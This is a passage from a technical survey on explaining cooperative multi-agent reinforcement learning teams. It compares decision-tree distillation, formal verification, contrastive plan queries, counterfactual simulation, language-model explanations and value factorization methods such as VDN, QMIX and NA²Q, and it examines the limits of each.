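HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER in the first two environments and did better in traffic. It was also much faster, taking about three and a half minutes for cooperative navigation, compared with nearly six hours for MAVIPER. The imitation trees caused very long queues, which shows how badly a tree can do when it learns only from the expert's own runs. In Ingolstadt, HYDRAVIPER's trees produced shorter queues than the networks they imitated, so they did not copy the networks exactly.

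### Performance is not agreement

Both papers judge the trees by how well they perform, not by how often they choose the same actions as the network. This makes sense for Milani and colleagues, who want to deploy the trees instead of the networks. But if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, the tree should be judged by how often its actions match the network's.

Bastani and colleagues prove that matching an expert's actions can conflict with earning a high reward. In a version of their example, the expert walks eight steps left along a corridor, turns into a side passage and collects a reward of 30. A policy that always goes left agrees with the expert at every step but one, but it misses the passage and earns nothing. Always going right earns 29.5 at the other end of the corridor, despite disagreeing with the expert nearly everywhere. VIPER's weights favor the policy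 that goes right.

*ReShap* (2026) reports a similar result in practice, comparing surrogates for a single agent that lands a spacecraft in a simulator. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78 percent of situations but earned only 46 percent of the agent's reward. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, agreed in 73 percent of situations and earned 198 percent of the agent's reward. An observer who judged by reward would pick logistic regression, even though it agrees with the agent less often and behaves quite differently from it.

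An agent and the tree that imitates it can also have equal scores but different faults. In a simplified version of Pong, a network and a VIPER tree with 31 nodes both played perfectly in tests. A formal check of the tree then found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The network didn't make this mistake, so someone who used the tree to look for the network's weaknesses would have reported a false one.

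VIPER also gives little weight to decisions that hardly affect the reward, even when they matter to a human observer. If a warehouse robot can take any of several equally good routes, its choice gets almost no weight, but a person working in one of the aisles would still want to know which route it will take.

### Can a person read the tree?

Because small trees are widely considered interpretable, Milani and colleagues capped theirs at depth 6, which allows up to 63 decision nodes per agent. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use the trees to predict anything.

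Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, went much deeper in a study from June 2026. Their drones move on a 20-by-20 grid, send each other one of 128 possible messages and try to capture three targets. Each drone's tree had a depth of 15 and about 1,800 decision nodes, or about 9,000 for a team of five. They measured fidelity as the share of 20,000 held-out decisions in which the tree chose the network's action:

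| Maximum depth | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| **10** | 91.2% |
| **12** | 95.4% |
| **15** | 97.9% |
| **20** | 98.3% |

The last step added about 2,400 decision nodes per drone and gained 0.4 percentage points. Deeper trees don't necessarily perform better. In all four of Chen and colleagues' environments, trees of depth 4 did slightly better than trees of depth 5 when training data were limited.

The choice of features mattered more than these last levels of depth. With only the drones' raw observations, trees of depth 15 reached 78.2 percent. The rest came from 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. A standard tree tests one number at a time, so a tree given only coordinates has to approximate the slanted boundary between "target A is closer" and "target B is closer" with a staircase of small steps. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) proves that the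 number of rules this requires can grow at least in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹, where d is the number of features and B is how finely the rules divide each one. With four features and ten divisions of each, that is on the order of a thousand rules. Good features make the tree smaller, but the reader then has to understand the features as well.

The fidelity of 97.9 percent is also for one drone at a time. If errors were independent, all five trees would match their networks in about 90 percent of steps, and with seven drones, at 96.8 percent fidelity each, all seven would match in about 80 percent. But the errors cluster in crowded situations, where an observer most needs an explanation of the teamwork. Of the disagreements between tree and network, 68 percent occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range.

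A person can still follow a single path through such a tree, since each path has at most 15 questions, and a language model can put the path into words, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). But a path explains only one decision. To predict decisions across the whole range of situations, a person has to understand the whole tree, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that deep VIPER trees are too complex for people to work through themselves. Farooq and Iqbal intend their full trees for verification software and don't expect anyone to read them. They suggest that auditors extract parts with 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

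A team's trees can be hard to follow even when each one is small. Five trees of depth 4 can contain 75 questions, more than a single tree of depth 6 can. Each tree also gives only its agent's next action, so to find out who will reach which target, an observer has to work through all five trees, move the agents, and start again for the next step.

### What software can verify

Farooq and Iqbal translated their trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. They checked 18 properties, and the five-drone team met 16 of them, including all five safety requirements. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3 percent, below the limit of 1 percent. The team captured all three targets in 43.8 percent of runs, short of the required 50 percent, and did not divide up the work as clearly as required.

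A model of all five drones at once would be too large, so the method calculates the probability of a collision for each pair and adds the results:

P(any collision) ≤ sum of P(i and j collide) over all pairs

This is a valid upper limit if the probabilities for the pairs are right. But a drone's behavior also depends on neighbors outside the pair. The method models those neighbors with statistics from 1,000 recorded runs, so Farooq and Iqbal don't claim a guaranteed limit, even for the trees.

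They then ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| **Any collision** | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| **Safe distance throughout** | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| **All three targets captured** | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| **Coordinated capture** | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, while those that depend on teamwork differ by about four points. There is also a mathematical bound on how much worse the network could be. It adds the tree's error rate, ε, once for each of the H steps in an episode:

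p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H × ε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

No probability can exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous. The evidence that the networks rarely collide comes from the simulation, which didn't need the trees. The trees can be used to recalculate the risk for other starting positions, but the result again applies to the trees, and someone would have to check it against the networks.

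### Soft trees, rules and programs

Another option is to train the agents as trees from the start, which avoids the question of fidelity. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *MIXRTs*, use soft trees, in which a node doesn't give a plain yes or no. It computes a weighted sum of all the agent's observations and a memory of earlier steps, and turns it into a probability of going left:

p = σ(w · o + v · h + b)

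Here o is the observation, h is the memory, w, v and b are learned numbers, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Each leaf contributes to the tree's output in proportion to the probability of reaching it. Another set of trees gives each agent a positive weight, and the team's value is the weighted sum of the agents' values. On three hard StarCraft maps, the teams won 72 to 85 percent of their battles, compared with 74 to 82 percent for VDN, a standard neural method.

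Each agent's values come from 32 of these trees, which Liu and colleagues describe as simple because each has a depth of only 3. Together, the 32 trees have 224 decision nodes, each with a weight for every observation. Depending on the map, the whole model has between 20,880 and 62,736 learned numbers, while VDN has between 28,297 and 39,250. Liu and colleagues asked 20 people to rate their explanations, but showed them only the agents' weights in the team value because there were too many features for non-experts to interpret. The participants rated these weights as helpful, but the study provides no evidence that anyone can read the trees.

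Logical rules can be shorter than trees because they can refer to any object of a kind. "Go to shelf X if there is an order for X and no teammate is closer" works for any number of shelves, whereas an ordinary tree needs separate questions for each shelf. *MARLeME* (2020) was an early software library for extracting symbolic models from trained teams. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) derived rules for each agent at several points during training, in a warehouse and in a game with an adversary, to compare the agents and track how their behavior changed. Rules need the same scrutiny as trees. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Multi-Agent RL for Interpretability and Probabilistic Decision Making* (2024) learns weighted rules for agents that share electrical power, but prints only the conditions with a weight above 0.1, so it can omit conditions that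 have a small effect.

Programs can express more than decision trees. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), a language model writes a policy in Python, tests it and revises it. Every agent runs the same program, which takes the agent's number as an input and can use it to make some agents cleaners and others gatherers. The division of labor is then written down in one place, unlike in a neural team. But the program has access to the full state of the environment, so it wouldn't work unchanged for agents that each see only a part. It also replaces a trained team instead of explaining one, as do the programs in *PolicyEvolve* (2025), which evolves rule-based code for multiplayer games, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), in which a language model writes one agent's program in response to the other agent's source code.

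Like trees, programs are hard for people to understand when they are large, so *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling, caps their depth at 4. Ready-made functions can also keep a program short. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, for example, one call finds a route across the map. A reader can see the agent's destination from that call but has to run the function to learn the route.

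## Answers to questions about a team's plan

A tree or a program covers every situation, but an observer usually has one question, often about something that did not happen. For example, an observer who expected Robot I to clear the obstacle may ask why it is standing still instead. A question of the form "why this and not that?" is called a contrastive query. Miller's 2019 review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which Boggess and colleagues cite, names contrast as a key property of a good explanation.

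Which answer is useful depends on the alternative a person has in mind. For example, when robot I is waiting, a person might ask why it isn't clearing the obstacle instead, and the answer is that the fire is still burning. If they ask why it is waiting while robot II works, the answer is that fighting the fire is robot II's job. A list of everything that contributed to the wait would be much longer and wouldn't answer either question.

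### When, why not and what

In their 2022 paper, Boggess and colleagues answer three types of question: when agents take an action, why they don't take it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. The researchers adapted a method that Hayes and Shah published in 2017 for single agents.

For a "when" question, the method starts from the policy abstraction, in which each state is a row of yes-or-no features. It labels the states in which the team took the action in question at least once as targets and all other states as non-targets. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, then looks for the shortest formula that is true of every target and false of every non-target. A template turns this formula into a sentence.

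A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose an aerial robot can rescue a victim only with help from one of two ground robots, and the question is when it does so. There are three features, and 1 means yes:

| Aerial robot detects victim | Ground robot 1 detects victim | Ground robot 2 detects victim | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| **1** | 1 | 1 | Yes |
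| **1** | 0 | 0 | No |
| **0** | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | No |

The targets are 110, 101 and 111. The algorithm compares them in pairs. If two rows differ in only one position, that position makes no difference, and a dash replaces it. So 110 and 111 merge into 11–, and 101 and 111 merge into 1–1. No further merging is possible, and these two patterns cover all three targets. With A for the aerial robot and G₁ and G₂ for the ground robots, the formula is

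(A ∧ G₁) ∨ (A ∧ G₂)

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The template turns this into: "The aerial robot rescues the victim when it and ground robot 1 detect the victim, or when it and ground robot 2 detect the victim." One of the paper's sample answers has the same form.

The word "when" in this sentence can refer to a state in which the robots attempt a rescue on only one visit in fifty, because a single recorded rescue is enough to make a state a target.

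For a "why not" question, the situation the observer asks about becomes the only target, and the states in which the team takes the action become the non-targets. The formula then describes how this situation differs from those states. In one sample answer, two robots don't remove an obstacle because neither detects it. An observer can't tell from this answer whether detection by one robot would be enough.

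### What the relevance filter adds

With three robots and six features each, the table has 18 columns instead of three, and the shortest formula can include coincidental conditions. Without a filter, the method's answer to the rescue question was that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the fire, or doesn't detect the obstacle. The task sets no such condition for a rescue, and the answer omits the need for a partner.

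Boggess and colleagues therefore have the user specify which agents, features and combinations of actions matter for each task. For the rescue task, only the two features about the victim remain, which leaves six columns. A state counts as a target only if the aerial robot and a ground robot attempt the rescue together. The answers are then shorter and include the cooperation between the robots, and the calculation is feasible for larger teams.

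But the need for a partner now comes from the user's list, so the answer partly repeats what the user already knew. The filter can also hide something the user didn't know. If the team has learned to leave the victim until the fire is out, an answer without the fire features can't reveal this.

The filter causes a different problem for "what" questions. Without the filter, the method lists everything the agent did under the given conditions, such as rescuing the victim, moving or waiting. The filter keeps only the relevant actions, and the method reports the most frequent of these, for example that the aerial robot is most likely to rescue the victim when it detects the victim. If rescuing is the only action on the relevant list, the method would give this answer even if the robot waited 90 times out of 100 and rescued the victim 10 times.

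### "Must" and "may"

These methods assume that all agents' tasks fit on one timeline. For teams without a common clock, the 2025 paper by Boggess and colleagues uses Hasse diagrams of many runs to answer the same three types of question. In each diagram, the method finds the point at which the agents complete the task in question and checks which other tasks connect to it through a chain of arrows. It marks the rest as uncertain for that run. When it builds the rows for Quine–McCluskey, it treats uncertain conditions as true to avoid missing a dependency. The sentence it generates uses "must" for certain conditions and "may" for uncertain ones.

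In the rescue team with a fourth robot, the arrows run from the fire to the obstacle to the victim, and the stairs are on a separate branch. An answer about the rescue would therefore be something like "For robots I and III to rescue the victim, the team must put out the fire and clear the obstacle. It may also need to check the stairs."

"May" means that the order of events is unknown, though readers could take it to mean "sometimes". Robot IV could have checked the stairs before the rescue in every run or in none. "Must" is too strong, since the method learns it from the order of events. The answer uses "must" whether the fire blocks the two robots' way or they always fight it first out of habit. Someone who wants to send them to the obstacle first needs to know whether the fire blocks their way.

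Uncertainty varies a great deal between answers. In a search-and-rescue test with nine agents and seven tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained nine certain conditions and two uncertain ones. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, it contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. The warehouse answer shows that timing information is missing, but it gives an operator nothing to act on.

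Even the certain part of an answer to "what happens next" can mislead. The method collects every task that came directly after the one in question in any of the diagrams. If task D follows task C in half the runs and task E follows it in the other half, the answer will be that D and E are completed after C, even though there may be no run that contains both.

### Proposing a different plan

An observer may have a whole plan in mind. The 2023 paper by Boggess and colleagues handles temporal queries, in which the observer lists some tasks in order and names the robots for each. The team may do any other tasks before, between or after those listed.

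The method first turns the list into a formula in PCTL*, a logic for describing how random processes unfold over time. For three tasks τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, the formula is

P>0 [ ◇( τ₁ ∧ ◇( τ₂ ∧ ◇ τ₃ ) ) ]

The diamond ◇ means "eventually", and P>0 means "with a probability above zero". The formula therefore means there is some chance that the first task eventually happens, followed at some point by the second and later by the third. A model checker, which is software that searches a model exhaustively, looks through the policy abstraction for a path that fits the formula. If it finds one, the answer is yes.

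If no path in the abstraction completes the proposed plan, the recordings may have missed the behavior, so the method collects more. It scores each abstract state by the number of steps of the plan completed on the way there, or minus infinity if the path has already broken the plan. It then runs the trained team again from the states with the highest scores, choosing those with the fewest recordings when scores tie, and adds the results to the abstraction. The experiments used ten of these extra runs, called guided rollouts, each at most 50 steps long.

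If the model checker still finds no path, the method looks for the first step that fails. Its targets are all states in which the team completes that task. It uses Quine–McCluskey to find a formula that characterizes them, then picks the part of the formula closest to the proposed plan. This part explains the failure and provides a repair. The method then checks the repaired plan and repeats the process until nothing fails. If the team never completed the task in any recording, the method gives that as the explanation and removes the task from the plan.

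In the rescue example, the team's own plan is to put out the fire, clear the obstacle and rescue the victim. The observer proposes a plan that does this in a different order and has robot I rescue the victim alone:

| Plan | First step that fails | Explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstacle (I, II), victim (I), fire (II, III)** | Obstacle | The fire has to be out first | Move the fire to the front |
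| **Fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I)** | Victim | Robot I needs robot III's help | Add robot III |
| **Fire (II, III), obstacle (I, II), victim (I, III)** | None | – | – |

A method that stopped at the first failure would not report that robot I needs help. But the plan after both repairs is the one the team already had, so the observer learns why the proposal fails without getting an alternative. Although each repair changes as little as possible, a series of small repairs doesn't always produce the workable plan closest to the original proposal.

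### How far to trust a yes or a no

Boggess and colleagues state that if the model checker approves a plan, the team can carry it out. Their proof relies on every transition in the abstraction coming from something the team did. But the abstraction can join real steps into a path the team never took, because its states record which robots have completed which tasks but not in what order. If the team does tasks A, B, C and D in that order in half its runs, and B, A, D and C in the other half, the model checker can approve the plan A, B, D, C, which the team never follows. Searching for one complete run that fits the plan would show whether the team ever follows it.

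Even a correct yes means only that the team has a nonzero probability of following the plan, so a plan it follows once in a thousand runs gets the same answer as one it follows every time.

A no is weaker still, because it means that the plan did not turn up. If a rollout has a 5 percent chance of showing the behavior, and the rollouts are independent, ten of them miss it with a probability of

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

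For a behavior with a probability of 5 percent, reducing the chance of missing it to 5 percent would take 59 rollouts. For a behavior with a probability of 1 percent, ten rollouts miss it 90 percent of the time, and reducing that to 5 percent would take 299. The recordings behind the original abstraction also count as evidence, but the method only runs rollouts when those recordings contain no fitting path. Boggess and colleagues claim a high probability of being right only if there are enough rollouts and they are long enough, and they don't calculate how many or how long that is. The explanations nevertheless use the word "cannot", where "did not in any recorded run" would be accurate.

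The paper also describes its explanations of failures as correct and complete. The proof shows that the procedure ends after dealing with every failure it finds in the abstraction, but it takes the explanations to be correct by definition and doesn't show that the stated reason is what stops the team.

### Differences and causes

Quine–McCluskey finds conditions that separate two groups of situations, but these may not be the conditions the agents respond to. The better a team coordinates, the less its recordings show about what happens when coordination fails. In the hand-worked case, suppose the team is so well coordinated that the aerial robot never finds the victim alone, so the row 100 never appears in the recordings. Since the algorithm receives only the targets and the non-targets, it can put the missing row on either side, and the shortest formula becomes A, meaning that the aerial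 robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim. This formula fits every recording but omits the need for a partner. It would mislead an observer in the case that matters, when both ground robots have broken down.

The 2023 rescue example has the same weakness. The paper explains why the obstacle can't come first with a formula that includes the fire, but a shorter description without the fire identifies the same state. On the path in that example, robot I has worked on the obstacle and not yet on the victim only in the state where the team has just cleared the obstacle.

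Researchers can test whether a condition matters by changing it and seeing what the agents do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that takes a similar approach to explaining the decisions of a self-driving car among other vehicles. CEMA goes back to a moment before the maneuver in question and simulates 100 ways events could have continued, with the other vehicles taking different routes. It then compares the continuations in which the car makes the maneuver with those in which it doesn't.

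The comparison gives two kinds of answer. One is about the car's purpose, and comes from the difference in average reward, r:

effect = average r with the maneuver − average r without it

CEMA calculates this separately for each part of the reward, such as travel time and collisions. If the car takes an average of 12 seconds when it changes lanes and 15 when it doesn't, the purpose of the lane change is to save time. For the other kind of answer, which is about what the other vehicles do, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the maneuver from features such as "vehicle 1 is slowing down", and ranks the features by their weight.

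In one scenario, a passenger asks why the car will change lanes and learns that this will shorten the trip. By asking further questions, the passenger learns that the vehicle ahead will be slower because it is going to brake and turn right. CEMA still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles to 20, most of them irrelevant. They judged its answers against explanations by the planner's designers, which is a better standard than whether passengers find the answers plausible.

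These answers still rest partly on correlation. A vehicle that is about to turn right also slows down, so both features correlate with the lane change, and the weights may not show which one the car reacts to. Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on one car that plans around others, not on a team that trained together, although they point out that a trained joint policy could supply the simulations. Someone also has to translate each question into a structured query by hand.

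In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) have a language model choose which simulations to run. The model can add or remove a vehicle, change a vehicle's maneuver at a given time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each simulation it drafts an explanation, then requests another simulation or stops. Removing a vehicle changes one thing at a time, so it tests for a cause more directly than comparing random continuations does. Across ten driving scenarios, the method raised the explanations' correctness ratings by at least 7.7 percent for all five language models tested. Another language model gave the ratings, so they are not evidence that people would understand the car better.

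Removing one agent at a time doesn't always show which agents in a team matter. If either of two robots could put out a fire, each seems irrelevant until someone removes both.

### Language models as speakers

Language models can replace rigid templates with ordinary prose and answer follow-up questions, but they can also produce false statements. In *Understanding Your Agent*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) try to limit this by giving the model a path through a decision tree trained to imitate the agent. For each decision, they put the questions and answers that lead to the agent's action into words, then add them to a prompt with a description of the environment and some worked examples. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, a 2025 follow-up, extends the tests to more language models and environments.

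The main tests use a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents follow one of three strategies: search every room first, deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, or walk a fixed route and ignore both. The researchers wrote these strategies by hand, so they knew the true reason for every move and could check the explanations against it. They compared the tree path with two alternatives: giving the language model recorded examples of the agent's behavior, and giving it no information about the behavior at all. These are the shares of explanations with invented content, for four of the seven kinds of situation:

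| Situation | Tree path | Recorded examples | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rescue at once, but the move also fits searching** | 5% | 38% | 32% |
| **Search first, distant goal** | 15% | 50% | 60% |
| **Search first, goal one step away** | 8% | 38% | 32% |
| **Fixed route** | 5% | 57% | 30% |

The rate was never above 15 percent with the tree path. Recorded examples sometimes gave worse results than no information, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more cautious when it has no information about the agent.

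One test used moves that fit both searching and rescuing. When the agent was searching, explanations based on the tree path identified its strategy 90 percent of the time, and the others never did. Without firm evidence, the language model produced explanations in which the agent went straight to the rubble and victims. Most people would expect this in a rescue mission, so the false explanations sounded sensible. In the 2025 study, participants' judgments about which explanations contained invented content had no significant relation to which ones did.

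A tree path also has limits as evidence. It covers only the current decision, so it gives little information about what the agent will do after reaching its goal. For rescuing agents one step from their goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly 40 percent of the time with the tree path and 75 percent with recorded examples. The tree can also be wrong. In the building, the trees matched the agents' actions between 83 and 100 percent of the time, but *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* reports only 78 and 75 percent in two other environments. If the tree reaches the right action for the wrong reason, the language model will give that reason in a fluent explanation, and checking the facts against the map won't reveal the mistake.

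Answers to follow-up questions need even more caution. People who could chat with the system asked, for example, what the agent would do if some feature of the situation were different. The prompt contains only the tree's path for the actual situation, so the answer is largely a guess. Running the tree on the changed situation would give a better answer, and running the agent itself would be better still.

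In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this guessing by using language models mainly as translators. One model turns the user's question into a formal query, conventional software calculates the answer, and another model puts it into words. The calculations concern conflicts, which are sets of goals that can't all be met, although dropping any one goal makes the rest possible. Suppose a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match conflict because both fall in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the software finds that the match must be dropped.

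Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system had translated 91 correctly. Some errors only led to an unnecessary request for clarification. Others are more worrying, because the system treated a new question as a follow-up and answered it without a new calculation. The researchers did not test whether the final wording was correct. This gap is significant because the main task in their study had 19 goals and 224 conflicts, so an answer often has to select or summarize and can leave out the conflict that matters.

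Their software works from a complete description of what each action requires and does, so when it finds that two goals conflict, no plan within that description can achieve both. An explanation of a trained team lacks this guarantee, because an answer such as "the robots can't do that" may rest on ten rollouts. A language model that words the answer would need to be given the number of rollouts and include it in what it tells the observer.

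## Dividing the team's value among agents and among goals

A plan gives the order of the work, but an observer may also want to know how much each robot contributes, or what the team gives up by choosing one plan over another. Value factorization quantifies the first by dividing the team's Q-value among the agents. Reward decomposition quantifies the second by dividing the Q-value among kinds of reward, such as rescuing victims and saving time. A team can use either technique without the other.

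### Factorization as a training method

The simplest factorization is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced VDN, which approximates the team's Q-value as

Q(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(a₁) + Q₂(a₂) + … + Qₙ(aₙ)

Each agent's value depends only on its own action and what it has observed so far. The learning algorithm adjusts all the per-agent values together until their sum predicts the team's shared reward. The sum is largest when every agent picks its own highest-valued action, so the agents can act separately without searching through the joint actions.

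Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, keep this advantage under a weaker condition. Their method feeds the per-agent values into a mixing network, which can combine them in complicated ways as long as the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A function with this property is called monotone. QMIX enforces it by keeping the weights of the mixing network zero or positive. A second network sets those weights in each situation, so how much the same per-agent value counts can vary widely between situations.

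Both methods are meant to make training work, and neither paper defines the per-agent values as contributions. Sunehag and colleagues don't require an agent's value to be the Q-value of any particular reward. Rashid and colleagues note that an agent's value is strictly a "utility function", because by itself it doesn't estimate a future reward. Interpreting that value as the agent's contribution needs separate evidence.

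In Sunehag and colleagues' Fetch game, two agents carry objects across a map, and the team gets 3 points for each pickup and 5 for each delivery. The agents are not told which of them earned a reward. Even so, a plot of the learned values shows each agent's value generally rising before its own pickups and deliveries. Each value can be read as that agent's share of the team's value here, because one agent causes each event and the team's reward is the sum of the agents' rewards.

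Dividing value among agents would be harder in their Checkers game than in Fetch. One agent earns the team 10 points for an apple, while the other earns 1 for an apple and loses 1 for a lemon. Lemons block the way, so the second agent should eat them to clear a path for the first. If each agent's value came from its own events, as in Fetch, the second agent would appear to lose the team points, even though it makes the 10-point apples reachable.

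### Reading the button game

To find the additive values that best fit the button game when all four cases count equally, start with the averages. An agent that presses gets 5 on average, one that waits gets 1, and the overall average is 3. The fitted value of each case is the sum of the two agents' averages minus 3. The table also shows the monotone function that fits best by the same standard, least squared error:

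| | Actual | Best additive fit | Best monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both press** | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| **Only agent 1 presses** | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| **Only agent 2 presses** | 0 | 3 | 0.67 |
| **Both wait** | 2 | −1 | 0.67 |

The additive fit picks the right joint action, but it values pressing at 4 more than waiting whatever the partner does. In the actual game, pressing gains 10 if the partner presses and loses 2 if the partner waits, and 4 is the average of the two. An observer who relied on the 4 would expect an agent to do well by pressing alone, when that is worse than both agents waiting.

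The 4 also depends on how often each case occurs in the data. If each agent independently presses with probability p, the fitted advantage of pressing is 12p − 2, as it was for an agent that learned alone. At p = 0.9, pressing looks 8.8 better than waiting, but if pressing is rare in the data, the fit picks the wrong joint action. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) derives the general solution and shows that it has the same dependence, because it measures each agent's value against the average result of the behavior in the data.

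The same derivation contains a term that the data leave undetermined, because it cancels in the sum. Here are two ways to divide the additive fit between the agents:

| | Agent 1 presses | Agent 1 waits | Agent 2 presses | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal division** | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| **Unequal division** | 10 | 6 | −3 | −7 |

Both sets of agent values sum to 7, 3, 3 and −1. In the second, agent 1 seems to help the team and agent 2 seems to hurt it, although the game treats them identically. Only the difference between the values of two actions of the same agent is fixed, so a chart that ranks agents by their VDN values may reflect accidents of training.

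A bad fit can also change what the team does. Rashid and colleagues built a game in which agent 1 first chooses between a sure reward of 7 and a second game that pays 0, 1, 1 or 8. The best additive fit to the second game is −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and after training with random actions VDN had learned −1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51. Its highest estimate was below 7, so it chose the sure reward. QMIX learned the four payoffs almost exactly and chose the second game to get the 8.

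However, neither QMIX nor any other monotone mixture can represent the button game. If agent 1's value for pressing is at least as high as its value for waiting, then the team's value when agent 2 waits must be at least as high if agent 1 presses as if it waits, which would require 0 ≥ 2. If agent 1's value for waiting is at least as high, the same reasoning with agent 2 pressing would require 0 ≥ 10. At least one of these cases must hold, and both lead to a contradiction. Rashid and colleagues state that, in general, a monotone mixture can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment. The best monotone fit above gives pressing alone the same value as both waiting, so it doesn't show the loss from pressing alone.

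This constraint limits learning as well as explanation. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, cites later research showing that the constraint can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, especially when the agents explore a lot.

Even when a monotone mixture is exact, the per-agent values may not measure contributions. In the example of the fire that either of two robots can put out for a reward of 10, each robot's value could be 1 if it sprays and 0 if it doesn't, and the team's value could be 10 if at least one of these is 1. This mixture is monotone and exact. But if both robots spray, each has a value of 1 even though either could stop without reducing the reward. The sizes of the values are also arbitrary. Values of 0 and 100 would work just as well with a different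 mixing function, so only the order of each robot's values is informative.

An observer can read the difference between two of an agent's values as its contribution if switching that agent's action changes the team's value by the same amount whatever the teammates do. For two agents with two actions each, with P for pressing and W for waiting, this means

Q(P, P) − Q(P, W) − Q(W, P) + Q(W, W) = 0

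In the button game, the left side is 12, and the additive fit is off by 3, a quarter of that, in every case. The learned values must also predict the team's results well, including for combinations that the trained team rarely chooses. Comparing agents requires first choosing a rule, such as Shapley values, for dividing what they produce together. If the condition fails, a VDN value can still be a fair average over what the teammates did in the data, but an explanation should state what those teammates did.

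### Factorizations designed to be read

Several newer methods build the factorization so that people can inspect its parts. Liu, Zhu and Chen (2023), in *NA²Q*, add a term for every pair of agents:

Q_team = f₀ + Σ αᵢ fᵢ(Qᵢ) + Σ αᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ(Qᵢ, Qⱼ)

Each f is a small neural network whose output can be plotted as a curve or, for a pair, as a heat map. The weights α, called credits, are positive, add up to 1 and change with the situation. Five agents need 15 terms and ten need 55, compared with 31 and 1,023 if every possible group were included. Three-way terms improved performance in the tests, but Liu and colleagues recommend stopping at pairs because larger groups are hard to visualize.

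A pair term doesn't solve the button game, even though it takes both agents' values as input. NA²Q also restricts the weights inside each f to be zero or positive, so the whole function is monotone and the contradiction above still applies.

Most of the evidence for these interpretations of the credits comes from individual moments in games. In level-based foraging, for example, agents 1 and 2 had credits of 0.02 and 0.03, while their pair term had 0.10. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two agents had learned to collect food together. But a high pair credit is not enough to show cooperation, because the pair term can also include value that each agent produces alone. If two agents each collect food worth 3 on their own, the model can put 3 in each individual term or all 6 in the pair term, and the total is the same.

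In StarCraft battles of three units against five enemies, an agent that fled from its teammates had a low contribution. Another agent had a high contribution of 1.089 while it was kiting, or drawing enemies along while staying out of reach. Liu and colleagues call kiting crucial to victory, but over many battles this agent's contribution was mostly negative. They suggest this may be because kiting got it killed earlier. If the agent's death helps the others win, a value that drops when it dies will understate what it did.

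They also trained ten models from different random starting points, and the curves varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.124. This shows that the readings are repeatable, but an additive fit to the button game would also give the same misleading 4 every time. The curves rise with each agent's value, but this is uninformative because the restriction on the weights forces them to.

NA²Q also produces attention maps, or masks, that highlight parts of an agent's observation. Liu and colleagues interpret them as showing where the agent is looking when it decides, and in foraging they highlight food. But the training objective for a mask M rewards it for reproducing the observation x while staying small. For a single entry, the main part of this objective is

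(x − Mx)² + M

This is smallest at M = 1 − 1/(2x²) when x² is above one half, and at M = 0 otherwise. An entry of 2 would get a mask of 0.875 and an empty cell would get a mask of 0, whether or not the agent uses either. The network that chooses the action receives the full, unmasked observation. A better test would change the highlighted entries and check whether the action changes.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *High-order Interactions Modeling for Interpretable Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, cover groups of any size without a separate term for each. Their method, QCoFr, mixes the agents' values through continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions:

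1 / (w₁·Q + 1 / (w₂·Q + …))

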